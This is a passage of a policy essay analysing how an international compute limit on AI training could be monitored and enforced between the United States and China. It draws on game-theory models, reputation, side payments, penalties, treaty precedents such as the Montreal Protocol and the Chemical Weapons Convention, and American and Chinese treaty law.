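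Coe and Vaynman also examine the Cold War, and the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They conclude that the conflict is common. Their evidence comes largely from what policymakers believed and said at the time, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to motives. A government that did not want its weapons limited could easily have used espionage as an excuse.

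The two governments would probably face a severe version of this conflict under a compute limit. Chips sit indoors and have many civilian uses, so each government would need to inspect the other's data centres closely. The inspectors would learn where those data centres are and how their owners protect them. Under the MIRI draft, members might later sabotage or bomb the same sites. Inspectors might also be able to steal a model.

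Some features of AI would make inspections easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous where civilian firms own the sites and much about the country is already public, which is truer of the United States than of China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties jointly build and guard, and hardware that could confirm a fact about a training run without revealing anything else. But Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often compensate with more physical access until such technology is ready. An early agreement would therefore need the most intrusive inspections.

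### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

If the parties did admit inspectors, they would not need to catch every violation. Gan measures monitoring by its intensity, m, which is the average number of findings a month that it would produce if one side were cheating. Findings arrive at random. If the compliant state has w months in which its response would still help, the chance of a finding within that time is

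1 − e^(−m × w)

In Gan's payoff table, a government receives 2.5 by complying, 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. It will comply if the chance of escaping detection is no more than

(2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 68%

A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough. With a response window of twelve months, this requires an intensity of at least

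m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / 12 = 0.383 / 12 ≈ 0.032

At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a continuing violation.

Some governments might still attempt a breakout because they misjudge the odds or value control more than Gan assumes, and 68% of those attempts would succeed. The parties would need about six times as much monitoring to lower that figure to 10%. The minimum monitoring that would deter a rational government may therefore be far too little for people who think one successful breakout would be a disaster.

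The threat to resume the race must also be credible. After a finding, the compliant government can no longer recover what it has spent on monitoring, so it compares only what it can still gain by restarting or waiting. In the example, restarting gives it a 60% chance of surviving with half of the strategic control, which is worth

0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2

Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in expected losses from the higher chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The benefit of 1.2 exceeds their total of 0.8, so the government would restart, and its rival should expect it to.

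A government that needed a month to bring its chips and staff back into service would have to learn of a rival's breakout a month earlier than one that could restart at once. Having inspectors switch chips off reassures a rival, but it also makes the chips slow to return to use. A government that kept everything ready for a restart might look as if it were preparing to cheat.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race. A true finding might come from a source that the accusing government would not want to reveal. Keeping the source secret would not prevent a restart, but it would make other governments less likely to believe the accusation.

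### How much monitoring would the parties pay for?

Each government in the model gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and it will not pay more than that for monitoring. Gan sets the cost for each at 27 × m, so the highest intensity they would both accept is

1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month

At the start of the pause, meeting the minimum of 0.032 costs each government about 0.86 of its gain of 1.5, leaving 0.64. If each spent its entire gain, they would have a 49% chance of detecting a breakout within a year. Limiting successful breakouts to 10% would require monitoring that costs each government about 5.2, which is more than its gain, so neither would pay for it.

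The parties can afford to deter a breakout only while the response window is at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. It matters because the actual window shrinks during the pause. Both sides stop developing stronger models but keep accumulating chips, so a follower that started cheating later in the pause would have more computing power and catch up faster. The leader would have less time to respond, even though its lead in capability had not changed.

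| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain left to each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The response window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost the governments more than they gained from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last through month 31.8, by which time the planned 36-month pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. If it cost twice as much, the parties would need a window of 13.8 months but would start with only twelve, so they would never agree. At the original cost, cooperation would end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if the leader took one month to restart, and at month 10.9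 if it took two.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the governments' payoffs for illustration and assumed the leader's twelve-month window. If that window also shrank as the leader's computing power grew, cooperation might last only until month 12.4. The example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its timing. Under a long pause with growing compute, inspectors would have to become faster or cheaper to keep deterring violations.

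Governments' estimates of AI risk can also shorten the agreement. If Gan uses the AI Futures Project's high estimate, the leader's threat to restart is not credible for the first six months, for the reason explained earlier, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In his lower-risk case, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the governments would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

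Rivals that are nearly equal have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the two could not reach an agreement at Gan's original cost, though they could at half that cost. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which is also below the critical window. But their estimate is for open competition, and a secret project might be slower.

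Inspections could make detection more likely and also lengthen the response window. Gan assumes that a cheating follower secretly runs its normal research programme. If inspectors were watching most of its chips, the follower would have to rely on a smaller hidden supply. A 25% cut in its own research speed would raise the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. If chip tracking kept all new chips from reaching the secret project, the project's computing power would stop growing, which would remove the main reason the window shrinks.

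Gan's model omits the security costs that Coe and Vaynman describe, and those costs could end cooperation much earlier. Suppose that admitting inspectors imposed a security cost of 0.3 on each government because of what the inspectors might learn. By month 12, this would cancel out the government's remaining gain. If the security cost were above 0.64, the government would refuse to join at all.

### Does monitoring make reputation unnecessary?

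In Gan's model, monitoring can deter a breakout even if neither government cares about its reputation, because the violator expects its rival to resume the race. Monitoring could also make reputations harder to earn. By Guzman's reasoning, other governments learn little when a state does what they expected. If they thought China had complied because inspectors were watching and the United States was ready to restart, they would have little reason to trust China more where nobody was watching.

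Reputation could still make the threat more effective. The added reputational loss of 0.5 considered earlier lowered the necessary chance of detection to 26%, and it would also shorten the critical window from 6.89 to about 5.4 months. Cooperation in Gan's main example would then last until nearly month 26 instead of month 18.9. This is a substantial extension for a loss equal to only a third of the agreement's value to each side.

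Damage to a state's reputation depends on evidence that other governments will accept. Inspectors' records and meter readings could persuade governments that took no part in the investigation, while secret intelligence might persuade only the government that gathered it. Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing evidence of cheating can also weaken a state's ability to detect it in future. If China cheated, the United States might therefore know enough to resume the race but reveal too little to damage China's reputation.

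A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by making it a violation to refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could also presume that a country that refused to cooperate was hiding something. Everyone would see the refusal, so the country's reputation could suffer before anyone proved that a forbidden run had taken place. But the refusal itself wouldn't be proof. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no forbidden weapons left to hide, and a state that had complied with the limits might still refuse an inspection because it feared espionage.

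Even with enough monitoring to deter a breakout, Gan finds that both governments may still race if each thinks the other will, so a reputation for compliance would again be useful. We can use his payoffs to calculate how confident a government must be that its rival will comply before it should comply itself. At the minimum monitoring intensity at the start of the pause, it must be certain. With 25% more monitoring, it must be about 64% sure, and at the highest intensity the two governments would pay for, 36% sure.

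A good record of keeping agreements could therefore let the parties do much less expensive monitoring, but only down to the minimum level. Below that level, a government certain of its rival's compliance would do better by cheating, and the more it trusted its rival, the safer cheating would seem.

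## Can payments and penalties do what reputation cannot?

In Gan's example, inspections deter a breakout because the compliant government would respond by resuming the race, which would leave both sides worse off. Governments could also agree in advance on other consequences for a violator. It could have to compensate the government it injured, or face a penalty, such as a trade ban, that hurts it without repaying anyone. A side payment, by contrast, is money, technology or access that a state receives for joining an agreement and staying in it.

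### Compensation

Guzman's call-centre example shows why compensation is attractive. The two countries preferred the weak terms because the United States was more likely to break the strong ones, and would lose 30 in reputation if it did. If it paid the 30 to India instead, there would be no joint loss. The strong terms would then be worth 100 and the weak ones 95, so neither country would have a reason to prefer the weak terms. Guzman concludes that damages would let states make more valuable agreements.

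This is not quite enough for a compute limit, because a breach would probably destroy the benefit too. In the earlier variation where none of the benefit survives a violation, compensation raises the value of the strong terms from 35 to 50 and of the weak terms from 82.5 to 85.5, so the governments would still choose the weak terms. But they could now set a larger payment without making the agreement less valuable to them jointly. If that raised compliance with the strong terms above 85.5%, they would prefer the strong terms.

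Gan's payoffs suggest how large the payment might be. A government that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out ends up with 0.6 instead of 2.5, so full compensation would be 1.9. The violator gains only 0.7. A duty to pay full compensation would therefore deter it if the chance of having to pay were above

0.7 / 1.9 = 37%

Compensation exceeds the gain because the two governments together receive 5.0 when both pause and 3.8 when one breaks out.

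However, states almost never agree to pay each other damages. Guzman knew of one exception outside commercial agreements, in the European Union, and he admits he cannot explain why damages are so rare. Governments may doubt that money deters violations, find it politically difficult to pay or accept damages, or expect violators not to pay. All of these would be serious problems for a compute limit. Voters might not forgive a president who accepted money as compensation for a lost military advantage, and a rival that had gained strategic control could refuse to pay.

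### A deposit

A violator could not refuse to pay if it had already handed over the money. Each government could deposit assets with a neutral holder, who would return them if the agreement ended lawfully and give them to the other side after a proven breach. To deter a breakout in Gan's example, the deposit would have to match the reputational loss of about 2.2 calculated earlier. Governments can choose the size of a deposit, but this one would be very large, since each gains only 1.5 from the agreement.

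Money would also be a poor deposit if a government expected superintelligence to make it far richer than everyone else. Chips might work better because losing them would make a state less able to win the race. Scher and colleagues mention an option along these lines that they left out of their draft. States would move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Suppose two states own a million chips each and keep 400,000 of them abroad. If one cheats and the host gives its chips to the other, the violator has 600,000 left and its rival has 1.4 million.

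This would deter a breakout only if the other side could discover the breakout before it succeeded. The host would also have to withstand pressure from the world's two most powerful countries, and it is hard to think of a host that could.

A deposit that goes to the accuser also gives the accuser a reason to lie. In the example, a false finding against its rival would be worth 2.2 to a government, more than it gains from the agreement. The parties could send forfeited deposits to an international fund instead, but they would then jointly lose from every violation, which is the waste that compensation was supposed to avoid. Either way, they would still need a tribunal that both sides trust to decide who had cheated.

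### How the ozone treaty attracted members

Side payments have a good record in protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the layer. Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigeration, so richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for much of poorer members' transition through a Multilateral Fund. The protocol also restricts members' trade in these chemicals with countries that have not joined. Shepherd (2014) points out in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste contain similar restrictions.

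The Multilateral Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2025 it approved 286 projects worth $138 million, covering 101 countries (the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025)). Much of its work now concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the costs the fund will cover, with a threshold of $13.76 per kilogram of HFCs for makers of domestic refrigerators. When a chemical plant closes, the fund can cover lost profits, compensation for workers and the cost of dismantling the plant.

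Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that payments and trade restrictions together made the Montreal Protocol self-enforcing. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives the example of India, which had planned to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, when members' trade restrictions were shrinking its potential export market and it could expect payments if it joined.

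Some invented figures show how payments and trade restrictions work together. Suppose that joining would cost a country 5, and that its membership would improve the treaty by an amount worth 1 to it. It would enjoy the rest of the treaty's benefits even as an outsider, so it will stay out unless members make joining worth another 4. Without restrictions, they must pay the whole 4. Suppose instead that restrictions cost an outsider 4 multiplied by the share of the world market that has joined. When half the market has joined, a payment of 2 is enough. When everyone else has joined, the country needs no payment. Each new member therefore reduces the payment needed to attract the next, and members have good reason to stay.

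Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol. His *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Kyoto failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was 30% above its target in 2005. Russia joined after receiving more emission allowances than it needed, and Canada and Japan obtained easier terms after the United States refused to ratify. These concessions were also side payments, but they weakened the limit itself. Members of a compute agreement would make the same mistake if they let a reluctant state train above the ceiling to get it to join.

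Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Guzman notes that states paid to improve their conduct may let it get worse first. A government might build data centres so that others would pay it to close them. The Multilateral Fund reduces this problem for HFCs by excluding factory capacity that a country added after a cut-off date of either 1 January 2020 or 1 January 2024. It also pays in instalments, and a country requesting the next one has to report what it did with the last, according to UNEP.

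Instalments matter because a state that receives its whole payment on signature has nothing more to lose by cheating. In the repeated-game condition with δ = 0.9, a payment worth 0.3 a year increases the temptation a state will resist by

0.3 × 9 = 2.7

if discovery is certain, and by about 0.8 if the chance of discovery is 30%. But the recipient must believe that the money will keep coming. Members of the Montreal Protocol have to replenish the fund periodically, and in 2023 they agreed on $1 billion, the largest amount until then (Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*). A payer's reputation therefore still matters.

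### Paying for disarmament

States have sometimes paid rivals to disarm. In 1991 the United States created the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. The programme led to a centre that gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work, as Scher and colleagues note. They suggest that similar incentives could help deter forbidden research by AI researchers who lose their jobs under a limit.

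Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, security assurances and at least $175 million in American aid. The last warhead left in 1996. Ukraine was short of money and did not have full operational control of the weapons, so giving them up was easier than it would have been for an established nuclear power. Ukraine could use the fuel and aid at once, but the assurances depended on Russia keeping its word, and Russia broke them when it seized Crimea in 2014. A state considering whether to give up its chips for a promise of protection would probably remember this.

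Russia also accepted American money to dismantle its own weapons while it was still a nuclear rival, but it had many weapons that it no longer wanted and could not easily afford to maintain. As its finances recovered, it became less willing to accept the programme's conditions, and let the main agreement expire in 2013. Neither the United States nor China has a similar surplus of AI chips that it wants to get rid of.

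### What could members offer in AI?

Chips are the most obvious inducement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and help share AI's benefits. Like the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, the agreement would use access to the same goods to reward members and penalise outsiders. Suppliers might find it fairly easy to coordinate because there are so few of them. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

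Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They suggest that countries could pool resources so that none would need a complete AI programme of its own. If the offers failed, they would use economic sanctions.

Inducements deter defection better when members can take them back. If members give a country a trained model's files, the country could break the agreement the next day and keep the model. If they instead run the model on their own servers, they can cut off the country's access within minutes. They can also stop supplying new chips, but the country would keep those it had already received. Those chips would normally soon be out of date, but the MIRI draft would ban research into better AI chips, which would help old ones keep their value and so weaken the threat to stop deliveries.

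These offers would suit countries with small AI programmes. Most of these countries depend on imported chips, and they would give up little by joining because they could not afford frontier training anyway. Their membership would still be useful, because an outsider approaching the frontier would give Washington and Beijing a reason to abandon the limit. Members would have to watch for smuggling. The Montreal Protocol created a black market in the chemicals it restricted, and AI chips are worth much more by weight.

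China is a harder case. The United States could offer it more advanced chips in return for joining a limit, but a secret project would need the same chips, so the offer would be reasonably safe only if inspectors could monitor them. The offer would also lose value to China as Chinese companies learned to make better chips themselves.

Relaxing the present export controls when China joined a compute limit would also let the United States threaten to restore them after a breach. The controls give China no reason to comply if they apply whatever it does. But American policy is moving toward tighter controls, as those announced before the Shenzhen summit showed.

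A payment from one government to the other cannot reduce their combined temptation to cheat. In the earlier example where the leader expected 60% of strategic control, the leader would gain about 0.3 by breaking out and the follower about 1.1. Suppose the leader gives the follower benefits worth 0.4, which end if either side breaks the agreement. The follower's temptation falls to 0.7, but the leader's rises to 0.7, because breaking out would also save it the payment. With a 32% chance of discovery, each would now need to have 2.2 at stake to be deterred, instead of 1.1 for the leader and 3.3 for the follower. The payment could save a limit that would otherwise fail because the follower had too little to lose, but it makes the leader harder to deter.

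Other countries could reduce both temptations by offering easier access to their markets or, in China's case, to chip-making equipment. They might do so because they would benefit from a limit that kept Washington and Beijing from racing. If defection carried no risk of discovery, removing the whole temptation would take benefits worth 1.4, nearly as much as each government gains from the agreement. Other countries seem unlikely to offer that much, particularly as each would prefer the others to contribute.

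### Who would punish a violator?

Countries that could penalize a violator have a similar reason to leave it to others. Every state that values the rule gains from the punishment, but only the states that impose it bear the burden. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma.

Thompson is nevertheless more optimistic than Guzman about punishment. In his model, a powerful state decides whether to impose sanctions, and other states then support or oppose them. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units from an unpunished Chinese violation and 6 from banning chip sales. It would impose the ban if other governments supported it. If they thought it was merely pursuing its own advantage, their opposition might add 5 to its loss from the ban. The total of 11 would exceed its loss from the violation, so it would do nothing.

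The United States could also buy support. If another government would be 3 worse off supporting the ban than opposing it, the United States could give that government benefits worth 3 and avoid the political cost of 5. Punishing China would then cost the United States a total of 9. But the threat would deter China only if the ban hurt China more than compliance did.

Thompson expects powerful states to punish a violation alone when they would capture enough of the benefit. The United States and China might well do so, since a breakout by either would badly threaten the other. The countries whose help they needed would have less incentive to take part. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply chips, memory or manufacturing equipment, and their companies would lose sales, while every country that feared the violator would share the benefit.

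Guzman observes that political leaders may gain support at home by imposing sanctions, even when the sanctions hurt their own citizens. This makes the threat of sanctions more credible, but it also gives other countries a reason to question the leaders' motives. For example, an American ban on chip exports to China after a breach would look very much like the policy Washington already follows for competitive reasons.

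Barrett gives an example of a trade threat that worked. After the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin. Barrett thinks this treaty arrangement works because the European Union had a reason to carry out the threat and the United States had a reason to give way. But he warns that very strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A trade penalty would have to be far larger than the European tariffs to deter a breakout, and it would hurt the countries imposing it much more.

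### The penalties in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge an accusation and five days to explain itself. If the governing council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions such as cyberattacks and military strikes. But challenge inspections require the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one at its own sites.

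A member could take a Protective Action without the council's permission, and the council would review it afterwards. This prevents a violator from protecting itself with a veto and lets each government judge its own evidence.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the danger. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A member that used force would have to announce what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government, and it would have to stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues state all this openly in the draft because they think a clear threat deters better and is harder to abuse.

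Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but China does. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would have to decide within hours whether the attack was as limited as Washington claimed. A promise made years earlier not to retaliate would offer little protection.

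The risk of war also affects whether the threat is credible. In the example based on Thompson's model, the United States lost 10 from a violation. If a strike carried a 5% chance of a war in which it would lose 400, the expected loss from striking would be 20, so the United States would not attack. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to kill everyone would put its loss from a violation far above 10 and might attack despite the risk. The threat is therefore most credible from a government that is very afraid of superintelligence, but that government would also be the most likely to attack on mistaken evidence.

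A less violent penalty would be to disable the violator's chips. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop a chip from working unless several parties regularly renewed its licence. They propose these for states that withdraw, but members could also refuse renewals after a breach. This would largely avoid the sanctioners' dilemma, since a government could punish a violator by doing nothing. But the locks would also let each side shut down much of the other's AI industry in an unrelated quarrel, and refusing renewals would not affect hidden chips without locks.

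### When a penalty becomes a price

Guzman assumes that a formal penalty adds to a violator's reputational loss. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that it can replace part of that loss. If a treaty sets a modest remedy for a breach, other governments may conclude that a state is free either to comply or to accept the remedy. A state that breaks the rule and accepts the remedy then looks cooperative, and only a state that refuses it seems to have broken its word. Brewster adds that negotiators sometimes want this result because it gives them flexibility.

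The steel dispute shows how such a price can work. WTO rules limit retaliation to the continuing harm and, as Guzman notes, provide no compensation for past harm. The United States therefore kept its tariffs for more than a year and removed them before it faced any retaliation. Barrett can reasonably call this successful enforcement, but it also suggests that a temporary breach brought little penalty. A compute limit would not work with a similar delay, since a state with enough chips could finish a forbidden run in days.

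Adding a small formal penalty could weaken a compute limit. In Gan's example, a violator gains 0.7 from a breakout that is certain to be discovered but that no other party responds to. A reputational loss of 1.0 would deter it. Suppose the parties add a fine of 0.5, and other governments begin to treat paying it as an acceptable alternative to compliance. If the reputational loss falls to 0.1, the violator loses only 0.6 in total, which is less than the 0.7 it gains, so it cheats.

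Brewster does not claim that every remedy has this effect. A penalty that takes away at least the whole gain from a breach can show that compliance is mandatory. Her examples come mainly from trade and investment, where a payment may leave both sides reasonably satisfied. In Gan's example, however, a breakout leaves the two governments jointly worse off, so the violator could not fully compensate its rival and still come out ahead. Other governments would therefore be unlikely to regard a fine as permission to train a model at a hundred times the ceiling.

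Developers will sometimes miscount their compute and slightly exceed the ceiling, and a modest charge could settle these cases without endangering the agreement. But MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only around a million dollars, so a company could easily treat such a charge as part of the price of a somewhat larger model. The parties would need to reserve the charge for honest mistakes and penalize deliberate or repeated violations much more heavily, for example by confiscating the chips.

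A violator should not be able to keep the model it trained. If it could pay a penalty, accept extra inspections and go on using the model, it would look cooperative while keeping its advantage. The MIRI draft lists four measures for the council, and deleting the model is not among them, although the list is open-ended. Inspectors could watch a government erase the files at a declared data centre, but it would be very hard to prove that no copy remained elsewhere.

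## Does the limit have to be domestic law?

Governments would sign a compute limit, but companies do most of the training it would restrict, and a treaty between states does not usually bind companies directly. If an American developer exceeded the limit and no American law forbade it, the developer would have committed no offence, but the United States might have broken its promise to China. Belfield estimated in 2024 that governments could at least concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, since only a few could carry out a frontier run, and only once or twice a year.

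A domestic ban would also help other governments decide whom to blame. Suppose inspectors find a forbidden run at a private data centre in China. If China had outlawed such runs and then prosecuted the company, other governments could reasonably believe that the company had defied Chinese policy. Without such a law, they would probably suspect that the Chinese government had wanted the run. A government could exploit this by letting a company cheat on its behalf and punishing a few managers if inspectors found out. Observers would therefore look at how heavy the punishment was and what happened to the model.

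### How a treaty reaches a company

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is a good model because chemical companies handle many of the substances it controls. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention bans states from doing, including by passing penal legislation. Each member must also set up a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention. An early OPCW paper quotes a model law that copies the treaty's main ban almost word for word after the opening words "No person shall". The paper adds that penalties may be criminal or administrative.

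A compute version might begin "No person shall train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP". It would also have to define how to count FLOP, make chip owners report what they have, set penalties and name an agency to enforce them. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would need more, because it relies on domestic police as well as intelligence agencies to find existing chips, and on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. A research ban would be much harder to write than a training ban, because a criminal law has to tell people in advance what they may not do, and nobody can measure a new algorithm in FLOP. A research ban would probably also face a First Amendment free-speech challenge in the United States.

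Article VII leaves a gap that would matter more for AI than for chemicals. It requires members to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons", which excludes companies. If an American developer set up a subsidiary in another country and trained a forbidden model there, a copy of Article VII would require the United States to prosecute any American engineers who took part, but not the subsidiary. Prosecuting the subsidiary would be up to the host country. Since developers already rent chips across borders, a compute treaty should also cover foreign subsidiaries and customers of foreign data centres.

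Many members have also been slow to pass the required laws. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported some implementing legislation by July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering all seven measures that the organisation expects even from a country with no declarable chemical plants. Twenty-seven members had reported no legislation, and only nine of them answered that year's request for an update. These figures are self-reported, and some members described weaker laws than they had reported in earlier years.

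Twenty-eight years after the Convention took effect, a third of its members still lacked complete laws. This may do little harm in countries with hardly any chemical industry. But a developer could choose a country for a data centre because it had no law against large training runs, and the fastest builders can finish one in about four months. A compute treaty could avoid this by requiring each state to pass its law before joining, or by keeping advanced chips out of countries that had not passed one, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would.

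Both the United States and China passed laws on chemical weapons. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the Convention. The same account says that China amended its criminal law in 2001 to punish people who endanger the public by illegally making, moving or storing toxic substances. It also says that China had received 710 international inspections by March 2025. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997 and passed its implementing act in October 1998.

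American courts later had to decide what conduct that act covered. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on a car door and mailbox to hurt her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the act to cover such a crime. A compute law would also raise doubtful cases. For example, if a developer trained ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and merged them, a court would have to decide whether it had conducted ten lawful runs or one forbidden run.

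### The American and Chinese routes

An American president could sincerely promise to keep companies below a compute ceiling but lack the power to do so. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, explains that many international agreements bind the United States under international law but have no force in its courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order was enforceable domestic law, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, a few months later.

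The routes differ in who must approve a limit and who can end it.

| Route | Who approves it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| US treaty | The president and two thirds of the Senate | The president alone, in modern practice |
| US executive agreement authorised by Congress | The president and both houses | The president claims this power unless the authorising law restricts it |
| US executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The president |
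| US statute | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | The same bodies, by passing another statute |
| Important Chinese treaty | The State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee | The same bodies, by a similar procedure |

Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties, and the Senate insisted on this when it approved several of them. But the 1972 SALT I interim agreement on strategic arms needed only ordinary majorities in both houses. The relevant statute (available on govinfo) requires a treaty or, as Mulligan notes, further legislation for limits on "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States in a militarily significant manner".

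It is unclear whether a compute ceiling would fall under that statute. A ban on large commercial training runs would not restrict weapons, but it probably would if it also covered the Pentagon's models. A president who lacked 67 votes in the Senate might therefore be tempted to exempt military models and argue that the rest was ordinary regulation, but this would leave out the projects that worried China most.

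Lowering the ceiling later might be easier, because it may not need another two-thirds vote in the Senate. In a 1996 opinion, copied on the Medical and Public Health Law Site (1996), the Justice Department advised that Congress can use ordinary legislation to authorise a president to change American obligations under an arms control treaty through a new agreement with the other parties.

Leaving a treaty takes far less agreement than joining one. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and Mulligan describes how presidents came to do it alone during the twentieth century. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. A lower court dismissed a similar suit by 32 members over the ABM Treaty. In 2020 the Justice Department went further and claimed that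 Congress could not even require a president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory. No court has endorsed that claim.

But a president cannot repeal a statute. If Congress banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP in a law that did not depend on the treaty, the ban would still apply to companies after a president withdrew from the treaty. The president could decline to enforce it, as President Trump did with the 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Apple and Google nevertheless kept TikTok out of their American app stores for several weeks in early 2025, until the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. An AI developer would have similar reason to hesitate, since the next president might enforce the ban.

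Congress could also override a limit without a formal withdrawal. When a statute conflicts with a treaty that has direct force in domestic law, American courts apply the more recent one. If Congress later passed a law permitting larger training runs, courts would apply it, though the United States would still be violating its promise to China.

On paper, China's leaders would find it harder to leave a treaty than an American president would. Under Lexiscn's English text of the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate important ones. Article 19, in the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires the government to leave a treaty by a procedure similar to the one it used to conclude it. An American president would face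 no equivalent requirement.

In practice, the Communist Party controls both bodies. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* describes rules that took effect in January 2023 and govern how the State Council and its departments take part in making treaties. A summary on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, states that officials must report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it. Ratification of a compute limit would therefore be good evidence that the leadership supported the limit at the time. If the leadership changed its mind, the Standing Committee would be unlikely to oppose it.

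### What present compute laws require

The best-known laws with a compute threshold use it to decide which developers have extra duties. None of them caps training, so a developer that performs those duties may train as large a model as it likes.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These are strong powers over sales in Europe, but a company that trained a model in America purely for its own use there might have no obligations under the Act, although people who fear superintelligence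 could consider this the most dangerous case.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents.

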